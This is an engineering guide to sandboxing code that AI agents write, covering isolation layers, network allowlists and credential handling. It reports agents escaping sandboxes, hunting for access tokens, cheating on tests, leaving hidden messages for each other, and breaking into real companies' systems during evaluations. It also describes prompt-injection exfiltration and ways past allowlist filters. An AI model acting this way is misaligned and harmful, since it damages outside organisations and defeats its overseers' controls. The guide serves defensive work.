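# Engineering requirements for running model-generated code in production sandboxes

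## What happens when an agent runs the code it writes?

A code-running agent is a language model connected to software that executes the programs the model writes. When a user asks a question in ordinary language, the model writes a short program to answer it, and the software runs the program, usually before anyone has read it. Chat assistants do this to analyse spreadsheets or draw charts, and coding agents do it to edit and test whole software projects. The practice has spread well beyond software companies. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 39% of economists regularly used coding agents.

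Since nobody has read the program, where it runs matters a good deal. It usually runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read, change, reach and consume. A production sandbox is one that real users and data depend on, unlike a laboratory set-up.

For example, a shop keeps its orders in a file called orders.csv, which contains the amounts 120, 80 and -50, the last of which is a refund. The owner asks an agent to calculate gross sales, counting refunds as zero, so the right answer is 200.

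A language model cannot open a file itself. As Gunsilius and colleagues explain, it is a neural network that repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment, so it produces only text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else. The harness assembles the model's input and checks its output for tool calls, which are structured requests to do something, such as run a command. It carries out those requests and adds the results to the input for the next round. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

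### One run, step by step

For the shop's question the model might write this program, in the language Python:

```python
import pandas as pd

orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
gross = orders["amount"].clip(lower=0).sum()
print(gross)
```

The first line loads pandas, a package of ready-made code for working with tables. The line beginning with "gross" changes every negative amount to zero, then adds up the column.

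Anthropic's *Code execution tool* lets developers have Claude models run such programs on Anthropic's servers. The model makes one tool call to create a file containing the program, say gross.py, and another to request the command "python gross.py". The harness passes that command to the sandbox, where it starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory. To use the disk or the network, a process must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which allows or blocks it.

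Anthropic's sandbox is a container, which is a set of isolated processes that share the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a layer of software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes the typical code sandbox as a Linux system in a container. Product names don't reliably show which of the two a team is getting. The documentation for OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, for example, defines the tool's "container" as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine". Containers start from an image, a stored template of files and packages, so pandas is already installed when gross.py imports it.

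The program reads the file, prints a number and ends. It leaves behind some text and a number. Whatever it printed is its standard output. Warnings and error messages go to a separate channel, standard error. The number is the exit code, which is 0 for success and anything else for failure, though this is only a convention and the author of a program can break it. The harness gathers all this and hands it to the model as text. In Anthropic's current format, a clean result for the shop looks like this:

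```json
{
  "type": "bash_code_execution_tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "srvtoolu_01ABC",
  "content": {
    "type": "bash_code_execution_result",
    "stdout": "200",
    "stderr": "",
    "return_code": 0,
    "content": []
  }
}
```

The field "return_code" is the exit code, and "tool_use_id" links the result to the request. The list at the end, empty here, names any files the program left for collection. Other providers return similar information in different formats. Google's *Execute code with the Gemini API*, for instance, describes a result with a single output field and, instead of an exit code, a one-word outcome (OK, FAILED or DEADLINE_EXCEEDED).

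The model now has the result in its input and produces either an answer for the owner or another tool call. Suppose the column in orders.csv had the heading "total" instead of "amount". Python would then raise an exception, an error that stops a program unless the code catches it. Standard output would be empty and the exit code would be 1. Standard error would hold a traceback, which lists the function calls in progress when the error occurred and ends with the error itself, here "KeyError: 'amount'". That is often enough for the model to check the headings, correct the program and run it again.

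This loop of writing, running and rewriting code is much of what makes such agents useful, but it needs a stopping rule. OpenAI describes a model that keeps rewriting failed code until it succeeds. Google's *Eksekusi kode*, the Indonesian edition of its Gemini guide, gives a limit of five new attempts after an error. *MuninAI* (2026), which presents an agent framework for research groups, sets the limit at three and stops sooner if the same error comes back, which it treats as a sign that the model is stuck. In all three, "success" means that the program ran to its end without an error, so the loop will stop at the first version that runs, even if the code is wrong.

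An agent can run the code it writes without a sandbox. OpenAI's *Shell*, a tool for running terminal commands, lets developers run them in OpenAI's hosted containers or on their own machines. Microsoft's *Use the shell tool with the Azure OpenAI Responses API* includes sample code for the second option. The sample, about twenty lines long, starts a command, waits up to 60 seconds, kills the process if time runs out, and returns standard output, standard error and the exit code. It does nothing to confine the command, which runs with the same rights as the harness. On the same page, Microsoft warns developers to always sandbox execution.

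A team that adds a sandbox also has to decide whether to run the harness inside or outside it. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends keeping the harness outside, on trusted machines, along with approvals, billing and audit logs, and giving the sandbox only the files and narrow credentials that the work needs.

### How this differs from ordinary deployment

In an ordinary software company, a programmer writes a program, a colleague reviews it, and tests check it. The same program then runs for months or years, while people find faults and make lasting fixes.

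The model wrote the shop's program for one request. If the owner asks again tomorrow, it may write a different one, because models generate text partly at random and, as Gunsilius and colleagues note, the same input can produce different outputs. A correct answer yesterday is therefore weaker evidence that today's program works than it would be with ordinary software. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining agent code under Linux, estimates that a single task may involve dozens of runs a minute, counting package installations, tests and generated snippets. It also points out that a team cannot list in advance everything such code will try to do, because the code does not exist when the team writes the rules.

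Often no one reviews the code before it runs. *STELP* (2026), a paper on safer execution of generated programs, describes several uses of agents that need code to run as soon as the model writes it, which leaves no time for a person to read and accept it. In Anthropic's hosted code execution tool, the commands normally run inside a single request to the company's servers, so the developer sees them only afterwards. Sometimes the developer has not even asked for code execution, because Anthropic provisions it automatically for its current web search tools, where Claude uses it to filter results.

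Asking users for permission may be a weak check. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval, but the company also found that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

The last difference is that the output goes to the model, and the shop owner gets a sentence based on it. A programmer reading the output directly at a terminal might see a warning or notice that a total looks low. If the model misreads a result or overlooks a warning, the owner has nothing to check the sentence against unless the product also displays the raw output.

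### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents by where the harm starts.

A user can cause harm through malice or carelessness. For example, a shop owner might tell the agent to run a command copied from a website without knowing that it deletes the folder containing orders.csv.

A model can take a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. According to the company, more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody had thought to write down.

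Problems can also start with an outside attacker. The attack specific to agents is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in a file, a web page or a tool's output as though it were an instruction from the user. If orders.csv had a column for customers' comments, any customer could write text for the model to read. Attackers can also use conventional methods, exploiting software faults in the harness or the sandbox.

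Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also led the agent to send the employee's stored credentials to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the run 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials in 24 of them. The user meant no harm, and the model did what the prompt requested. Tests of one prompt can't establish how often this happens elsewhere, but they show why the company puts containment first. Defences inside the model look for departures from what the user wants, and here the request came from the user. Keeping the credentials out of the sandbox would have prevented the leak, and a team can do that without predicting whether the fault will lie with the user, the model or an attacker.

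### A secure sandbox can still give wrong answers

Code execution can fail without an attacker, a careless user or a misbehaving model. On 14 February 2026, Anthropic released a change that made two of its services incompatible, and requests that used the code execution tool began to return errors. Anthropic fixed the problem about ten hours later, according to its incident report, *Issues with Code Execution Tool* (2026).

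Isolation itself sometimes causes failures. Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork originally ran the whole agent, including its harness, inside a virtual machine, so any failure during the machine's startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the harness outside and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help with the fault. The company judged that this reduced security only minimally, because the virtual machine still controlled what the code could access.

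Failures like these are at least easy to see. Suppose the model leaves out the step that turns refunds, which are negative amounts, into zero. The program adds 120, 80 and -50 and prints 150 instead of 200. The result has the same form as the clean one above, with an empty standard error and an exit code of 0. No secret has leaked and no other customer's data has changed, so a security engineer would find no problem, but the shop has the wrong figure. This is a silent failure, one whose result has the form of a success.

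Security concerns what a program can do to things outside its task, and reliability concerns whether the task comes out right. *MuninAI* makes the same distinction, noting that a script can run without error and still use the wrong variable, formula or unit. The framework labels each piece of code it returns as executed, compiled or linted (a program has checked the text for likely mistakes), so that users at least know how much checking has been done.

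*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) shows how wide the gap between handing in work and solving the task can be. Four models worked on 50 tasks over 1,750 runs. One of them handed in work every time, but an external check found that it had solved 44%. That is one model on one set of tasks, and the rate for short data questions like the shop's could be quite different. Jarmak also finds, from a review of 164 scholarly works and a body of practitioners' reports, that many apparent failures of the model begin elsewhere in the system. A wrong total may come from a bad program, but also from an old version of pandas in the image or a copy of orders.csv left over from last week.

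A design choice that helps security can hurt reliability. Anthropic's container has no internet access, which closes off an obvious route for stolen data but also means that a program will fail if it needs a package that isn't pre-installed. Other choices help both. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, argues that a controlled boundary also makes runs reproducible and failures therefore easier to diagnose.

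### What a team has to decide

Before an agent runs its first program on real data, someone has to settle:

- what separates the code from the host machine, from other users and from secrets;
- which network destinations, if any, the code can contact;
- how much time, memory and disk space a run gets;
- which packages the image contains, and in which versions;
- which files and variables survive from one run to the next;
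- how the harness reports exceptions, timeouts and other failures to the model;
- what the system logs, and who reads the logs;
- which tests the sandbox has to pass before an agent uses it.

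## What should separate the code from the host, other users and secrets?

A program normally gets all the rights of the process that starts it. If a harness on a web server runs gross.py directly, the program can open any file the harness can, which may include other shops' orders and the database password. Most generated programs will never try to open those files, but separation protects against the few that do, even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens.

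### Why a time limit and a working folder are not enough

Many harnesses start by running each program in its own folder and killing it after a set time. *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) describes such a harness, built to test model-written programs for analysing electricity grids. It redirects output files to a working directory, replaces calls that would open a window or a browser with dummies, and stops a benchmark program after 60 seconds. The paper states that these measures protect the evaluation and do not form a security boundary.

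A working directory is only the default place a program looks for files, and the program can open files elsewhere by giving a fuller path. A time limit stops endless loops, but code can read a password in a few milliseconds. The harness also had no network isolation, list of permitted files or resource quotas, and it ran the benchmark programs inside its own process, with its own privileges. For production, Wu and colleagues recommend a container or virtual machine, with the network off by default and write access limited to a scratch area for each job.

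### Restrictions inside the language

The easiest real restriction to add is a limit on what a program can do in Python itself. In *ExecuGraph*, Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues (2026) run each program in a fresh Python process without the built-in functions that execute text as code, and they block imports of packages that give access to the operating system. They consider this sufficient for their experiments but say that production use against adversaries would need stronger isolation. *CodeV* (2025), a paper on models that write code to examine images, describes scanning the program's text and rejecting anything that would delete, move or rename files.

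Checks like these catch accidents well. They are weaker against code written to evade them, because Python offers many routes to the same operation and whoever writes the rules has to foresee them all. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, went further and wrote a replacement Python interpreter for its agent library, smolagents. The interpreter performs only operations that the company has defined, imports only listed packages and caps the number of steps. Hugging Face had seen no damage in use but warned that the design was not completely secure. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, attackers could bypass the restrictions in version 1.14.0 and run their own code. By default the interpreter ran in the user's own environment, so a fault in it exposed that environment.

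*STELP*, which translates each program into a restricted form, has the best results for this approach. It breaks the program into its grammatical parts, rejects any part outside a permitted subset of Python, and executes the rest statement by statement with limits added. In testing, it blocked all 470 unsafe samples and allowed 98.1% of 164 safe ones, while CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, blocked 68% and allowed 93%. The mean delay was 4.93 milliseconds.

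Those figures probably overstate how well the method works. The authors based the permitted subset on the minimum that the safe samples needed, so it excluded almost anything unusual. A team that serves open-ended requests can't tailor the subset this way. For example, gross.py needs pandas, so a rule against outside packages would block it. Allowing pandas lets in a large library that can itself read and write files, while the checker inspects only the model's few lines. The authors recommend combining their system with other layers, which seems right.

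### Process sandboxes and containers

A process sandbox is an ordinary process that the kernel blocks from accessing most of the machine. These limits apply whatever language the program uses, and they also cover any programs that the process starts. Common tools for setting up a process sandbox are bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS.

*CodeAlchemy* (2026), a paper on rewriting code at scale, used bubblewrap for lightweight isolation while executing millions of code files, with 288 sandboxes running in parallel on 12 machines. The code could read the host's files but not change them, except for a list of sensitive folders that it could not access at all. Anything it wrote went to memory. Relying on a list of blocked folders is risky in production, since the code can read any sensitive folder that someone forgot to include.

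A container gives the code its own file system, built from an image, and its own view of processes and the network. How much it protects depends on its settings, and in Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* the rating for Docker containers is simply "setup dependent". A fairly strict version for the shop would look like this:

```bash
docker run --rm --read-only --user 1000:1000 \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
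  --network none \
  -v /srv/job:/work:ro -w /work \
  agent-image python gross.py
```

The first line creates a container that Docker deletes afterwards, gives it a read-only file system, and runs the code under an ordinary account instead of the administrator's. The second removes the program's "capabilities", the units into which Linux divides an administrator's powers, and prevents it from gaining new ones. The third cuts off the network. The fourth gives the container read-only access to a single host folder, which contains gross.py and orders.csv. Anthropic's example also limits memory and the number of processes, and filters system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel.

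*EffGen* (2026) presents an agent framework for small models, with similar settings as its production default. If Docker is unavailable, the framework automatically switches to a process sandbox. It runs code directly on the host only if a developer selects that option. The automatic fallback keeps the agent working, but a team relying on containers should check that its code is actually running in them.

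Programs in process sandboxes and ordinary containers make system calls to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program reach the host and, from there, other users' data.

### gVisor and virtual machines

gVisor puts a substitute kernel between a container and the real one. It is an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls and answers most of them itself. An attacker would have to find a fault in gVisor first, and would then still have only limited access to the host's kernel. OpenAI took this route early. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that its authors chose gVisor because containers under Docker can share the host's resources.

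Anthropic puts the slowdown at roughly zero for pure calculation, a factor of two for simple system calls, and a factor of 10 to 200 for programs that constantly open and close files. gross.py opens a single data file, but importing pandas opens many more.

With a virtual machine, the processor helps separate the code from the host. The machine also runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and a flaw in it doesn't directly endanger the host's kernel. Stripped-down virtual machines are faster and lighter than conventional ones. Firecracker, a hypervisor for small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

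| Layer | What it stops | What can defeat it | Cost |
| - | - | - | - |
| Rules inside Python | Accidents and known dangerous calls | Any route that the rules miss | A few milliseconds; some legitimate programs fail |
| Process sandbox | Use of files and network addresses outside the permitted ones | A kernel flaw, or a forgotten file | Very low |
| Container | The same, and sight of the host's processes | A kernel flaw, or loose settings | Low |
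| Container with gVisor | Most direct contact with the host's kernel | A flaw in gVisor | None for calculation, high for heavy file use |
| Virtual machine | Direct contact with the host's kernel | A flaw in the hypervisor or its simulated devices | Usually the highest, but small with Firecracker |

No layer in the table prevents code from doing harm with the access it is allowed. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), a study of agents that call tools by writing code, found in tests that attacks that stayed within the sandbox's permissions still worked.

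### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it contains three of its products, and it had chosen a different layer for each.

In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container whose files last for one session. This setup is meant to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and keep customers apart. Because nothing runs on the user's computer, Claude can't work in the user's own folders.

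Claude Code runs on a developer's machine and originally relied on asking permission. Anthropic later added a process sandbox in which commands can read files and write inside the project folder, with the network blocked by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that file and network limits are both necessary, because an agent with an open network could send out any key it could read, and an agent free to change any file could undo the network limits.

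Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that never depends on the user's judgement. It chose a local virtual machine that can access only the folder the user selects and a settings folder. Two of its six isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel and would keep working even if the agent gained full control inside the virtual machine.

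The agent loop, the part of the harness that passes requests and results between model and tools, was at first inside that virtual machine too, and no outside process had the authority to grant an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can get a command run outside the sandbox. Because of Cowork's startup failures, Anthropic moved the loop to the host but left code execution inside the virtual machine. Its view that this weakened security only slightly is sound for the generated code, but doesn't cover faults in the harness, which now runs directly on the user's computer.

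Anthropic has since offered business customers a related split. According to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*, the loop runs on Anthropic's infrastructure while the tools run on the customer's systems.

Across all three products, the hypervisors, gVisor and the kernel's system-call filter held up, but the parts that Anthropic had built around them failed. A network proxy let data out through an approved address. Anthropic also received three reports between mid-2025 and January 2026 of code that could run during Claude Code's startup, before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. It fixed this by delaying the use of a project's settings until the user agrees. One company's account of its own incidents doesn't prove that the established parts have no flaws. But attackers have been trying to break those parts for years,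 and new connecting code hasn't been tested that way, so a team should spend most of its review time on the code it wrote itself. Claude models have also escaped sandboxes in the past, which is another reason to choose limits that don't depend on the model's cooperation.

### What human approval adds

Isolation also reduces the need for permission prompts. Claude Code's users approve about 93% of these prompts, and adding the process sandbox cut their number by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

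That second figure measures interruptions and doesn't directly measure harm, and Anthropic's staff may not be typical users. The safety argument is that people will pay more attention to 16 questions than to 100. This is plausible, but the company gives no figures to support it. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, and interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to supervise the whole task rather than each step.

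A sandbox also needs upkeep, because each new ability must be configured. For users who find that too much work, Anthropic offers auto mode as an alternative, in which a second model judges actions before they run. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The 17% is a rough estimate because there were so few cases, but even half that rate would be too high for a sole defence. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox.

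### Keeping secrets outside

Developers often pass passwords and access keys to a program through environment variables, named pieces of text that a process receives when it starts. OpenAI warns that code written by an agent can read these variables. Its *Sandbox security* adds that storing a key in a secrets manager doesn't help if the manager then copies the key into the sandbox.

The usual solution is to give the code a placeholder instead of the real credential. In OpenAI's version, the developer puts the real token in a vault and lists the hosts that may receive it. The sandbox gets an environment variable, say GITHUB_TOKEN, with a meaningless value. The program sends that value in a web request, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real token if the destination is on the list. If the program prints the variable, it outputs only the placeholder. Docker does much the same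 in its sandboxes, looking up the credential on the host.

This prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. A program that can send requests to GitHub through the proxy can do anything there that the token allows, so the token should allow very little. In the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic's proxy also checks each request to the version-control system, for instance to confirm that the agent is changing only its assigned branch, and attaches the real credential only if the request passes.

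A program can't use a placeholder to sign a document, because the calculation needs the actual secret. For this case, OpenAI advises keeping the key in the application and offering signing as a separate tool. Changing a secret in the vault doesn't update a sandbox that is already running. Deleting the secret doesn't cancel the token with the service that issued it, so after a leak someone has to revoke it there.

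The shop needs none of these mechanisms. The harness can use the database password to fetch the orders, save them as orders.csv and pass only that file to the sandbox, so gross.py runs without access to any secrets.

### Which files the code can read and change

Claude Cowork offers three settings for a folder: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. Read-only is enough for orders.csv, since the program only adds up a column. If the owner also wants a chart, the program can write it to a separate output folder. The no-delete setting may not protect the data, because a program with permission to write could still erase the contents of orders.csv.

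Read-only access stops code from changing a file, but the code can still read it. Configuration files in project folders often contain passwords and cloud keys, and Anthropic suggests copying in only the files that the task needs. An overlay can help when an agent has to edit many files. The agent appears to change the originals, but the system stores its changes in a separate layer, which a person can inspect and then apply or discard.

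Anthropic also warns about symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A link inside a permitted folder can point outside it, so the harness has to find the link's destination before checking whether access is allowed.

Each user needs their own environment. OpenAI gives each session its own workspace, and sharing a folder between sessions would undo that separation no matter how strong the sandbox is.

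### Is a virtual machine always the right choice?

OpenAI's security guide recommends isolated machines, "such as virtual machines", with good reason. Virtual machines keep generated code away from the host's kernel, and with Firecracker, speed is much less of an objection than it used to be.

Even so, a virtual machine isn't always the better choice. Anthropic rates both virtual machines and gVisor as excellent if set up correctly. It notes that virtual machines aren't automatically more secure, because their safety depends on the hypervisor and on the code that simulates devices. Its own chat service, which runs code for large numbers of strangers, uses gVisor. Virtual machines also create problems, such as the startup failures in Cowork and a loss of visibility for security software on the host. And a virtual machine would not have stopped Claude Code from sending out an employee's credentials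 in the internal exercise if those credentials had been inside the machine and the network had been open.

How strong the isolation should be depends on who would suffer from an escape and how much the agent can do. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 papers in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* and concluded that more flexible agents generally give attackers more to work with. A service that runs code for many customers on shared hardware should use gVisor or a virtual machine, because one kernel flaw could expose all of them. A developer working alone on a laptop can reasonably accept a process sandbox with the network off, provided that it can't reach valuable keys. If the shop's agent is part of a hosted product, it should be isolated like any other shared service, even if gross.py looks harmless, because the next customer's program will run on the same machine.

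## What should the code be able to reach over the network?

gross.py doesn't need a network, because its data is already in the sandbox, so cutting the connection costs the shop nothing. Other requests need more. If the owner wants the total in euros, the program has to get an exchange rate from somewhere, and an agent that researches competitors' prices may need websites that nobody could list beforehand.

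A team can give the sandbox no network at all, allow only the destinations on a list (an allowlist), or leave outbound access open.

| Policy | Tasks it permits | Harm that remains possible |
| - | - | - |
| No network | Calculations, charts, file conversion, tests on local files | Damage to files in the sandbox; wrong answers when a program needs outside data |
| Allowlist | The same, plus calls to a few known services | Anything those services let a visitor do, which may include storing stolen data |
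| Open | Almost anything, including web research and downloading unfamiliar tools | Sending out any file the code can read; fetching harmful code; attacks on other people's systems |

The network policy restricts the code but not the agent's other tools. For example, Claude filters web search results inside Anthropic's offline container, so text written by strangers can enter the container. Data can also leave, because the model can include a program's output in a request it makes with another tool. A team that turns the network off to protect private data should check what the agent's web tools can send.

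### What the providers allow by default

Anthropic's tool and Google Cloud's *Code Execution* both run code without network access, but Google's sandbox includes requests and httpx, two Python packages for contacting web servers. If a model checks whether requests is available, the check will succeed, and so will the import. The program will fail only when it tries to contact a server.

OpenAI's products differ in the network access they allow. *Create container*, the reference page for OpenAI's general-purpose containers, lists two network policies, "disabled" and "allowlist", with no fully open setting. OpenAI's hosted agent sandboxes have three settings ("enabled", "disabled" and "restricted"), and the default is "enabled", which allows all outbound access. A developer who moves a job from a container to an agent sandbox without setting a policy will open the network, perhaps without noticing.

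Turning it off takes one line. OpenAI's own example for these sandboxes asks an agent to add up a column of numbers, which is nearly the shop's task, and it includes that line:

```json
"environment": {
  "type": "openai_hosted",
  "network": {"access": "disabled"}
}
```

An open default is convenient because agents often download tools or look things up. Certain tool servers, small programs that give an agent extra abilities, also currently work in OpenAI's hosted sandboxes only with the network enabled. But a closed default is safer for a team that hasn't thought about network access. If a program needs access that the default blocks, it fails and someone investigates, whereas an unnecessary open connection causes no error and can go unnoticed for months.

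In a larger team, one person can set the limit on network access for everyone. OpenAI lets developers save a configuration as a template, and a session that uses the template can narrow its network policy but can't widen it.

### How an allowlist works

A program normally contacts a server by name, such as api.example.com. The computer looks up the name's numeric address, then connects to that address. Filtering by address is awkward because addresses change and large hosting companies serve many unrelated websites from a single address. Most allowlists therefore work by name and rely on a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards the sandbox's traffic.

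The sandbox has no route to the outside except through the proxy. To reach api.example.com, the code passes that name to the proxy, which checks it against a list of allowed names. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up the address and opens the connection; otherwise, it refuses the request.

Nearly all web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read the server's name but not which page the program requests or what it sends. To inspect those, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which requires the sandbox to accept the proxy's certificate in place of the real server's. This takes extra work, and some programs reject the proxy's certificate.

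Allowlists often block requests that a developer meant to allow. OpenAI's restricted mode takes between 1 and 100 exact host names, without wildcards, paths or port numbers, so an entry for example.com doesn't cover api.example.com. Redirects also cause confusion, because a server can send the program to a different host and most web libraries follow automatically. Download sites often do this because they keep large files on separate storage servers. The proxy then blocks the new host if it isn't on the allowlist, even though that host appears nowhere in the program. OpenAI recommends checking for redirects when a request is blocked.

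Code in a sandbox that blocks connections but still allows any DNS lookup can leak data, because lookups send messages to outside servers. The usual remedy is to let only the proxy do lookups, and only for names on the allowlist.

The proxy should refuse connections to internal addresses unless a task needs one. A sandbox in a company's data centre may be unable to reach any public website and still be able to contact the company's databases. Cloud providers also run a service at a fixed internal address that gives credentials to programs on the machine. The proxy should check both the requested domain name and the address it resolves to, because the owner of a permitted name can point it to an internal address.

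The strict Docker command for gross.py avoids all of this, because "--network none" also cuts off the internal network and any lookup service.

### Each entry allows everything the destination can do

Anthropic thought of an allowlist as a list of safe destinations until an outside researcher reported a problem with Claude Cowork.

Cowork's allowlist included api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's own service, which the product can't work without. The attack began with a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list, and the virtual machine worked as designed throughout.

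Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because allowing its own address had given the code access to every function available there, including uploads to anyone's account.

To fix this, it added a proxy that checks who is making each request as well as where it is going. Each virtual machine gets its own token for the session, and the proxy rejects any request to Anthropic's service that carries a different key. It also blocks request headers that would cause Anthropic's servers to fetch material themselves. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell requests from Cowork apart from other customers' requests. But code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

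Anthropic could write such a narrow rule because it runs the service and knows what a proper request looks like. A team that allows access to another company's service can enforce part of such a rule. If the team's proxy attaches the credential, as in the placeholder arrangement for secrets, the proxy can also remove any other credential the code tries to send.

Before adding an entry, the team should ask whether the destination can store data or pass it on to someone else. File storage and code-hosting sites can, and so can most services that let anyone open an account. A source of exchange rates is much safer, but the code could still send data out by putting it in the address of a request. For the shop, the harness could fetch the rate itself and save it next to orders.csv, so that the sandbox could stay offline.

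An allowlist can also fail because of a fault in the filter. In October 2026 AIR, a security startup, reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for running code in isolation. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that data could reach an unapproved destination through an approved server, without the sandbox contacting that destination directly. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw. It said that Vercel needed time to work out a patch, and Vercel had not commented by 13 October. Teams can't rely on a log of the sandbox's connections to find this sort of leak, because the log would have shown nothing unusual. Keeping private data out of any sandbox with network access still helps.

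### Test environments that were not closed

Between July and September 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each case, the company had believed the models could not reach the internet.

OpenAI (2026) published the first report, on 21 July. The company had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of their usual refusals reduced. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but code inside it could install software through an internet-connected internal service that fetched packages from public sources and kept copies. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to get out of the sandbox, and worked out that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face's production systems to get the solutions.

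OpenAI's August technical report shows that the trouble had started earlier, without any break-in. The sandboxes shared a package-service login that let them write files as well as download them. From May, agents that were supposed to work separately used those files to leave each other messages. OpenAI had provided the service for installing packages, but write access also let agents store and exchange information, much as Anthropic had allowed uploads by allowing connections to its own address.

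OpenAI first responded in July by tightening its infrastructure configuration, which slowed research somewhat, and reporting the flaw to the service's vendor. The August report describes a larger redesign. High-risk code may no longer have internet access, either directly or through another connected system, apart from a cached service for specific needs. Two independent layers of controls enforce this, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines, and further controls are meant to stop code from changing its own network limits. A team that installs packages before cutting off network access doesn't need a package service in the sandbox.

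OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. An outside evaluator, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models did not need to escape.

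In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company instead and attacked it in four runs, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

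In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment. It had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first review had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which seemed to have believed that everything they reached was simulated. But by September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

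Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been closed as intended. That is consistent with its criticism of the models, because a model with poor judgement is much less dangerous to outsiders if it can't reach them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the practical changes. Cybersecurity tests now run without internet access by default, and the sandbox may connect only to the model's own service. The keys for that service stay outside the sandbox, which is sensible because the Cowork attack went through the same service. Testers must verify the configuration before every evaluation. For its internal tests, Anthropic also built an automatic monitor that looks for unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

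In September, Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular was again running the tests, and internet access was again open by mistake. The model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Meta had disclosed a similar case involving the same evaluator.

The incidents at four companies were not necessarily independent failures. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the evaluator Irregular, attributes the disclosures that followed Anthropic's to the same underlying problem. It reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The low rate helps explain why nobody noticed them. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing one. But the open connection was there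 in every run, and a single request from inside the sandbox could have revealed it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents in a cybersecurity test internet access so that they could download tools, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI now requires internet access to be "actively justified rather than a default".

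An image with the tools already installed would have met the need AISI described. An allowlist might not have helped much, because the agent submitted its code through GitHub, which many teams would readily allow.

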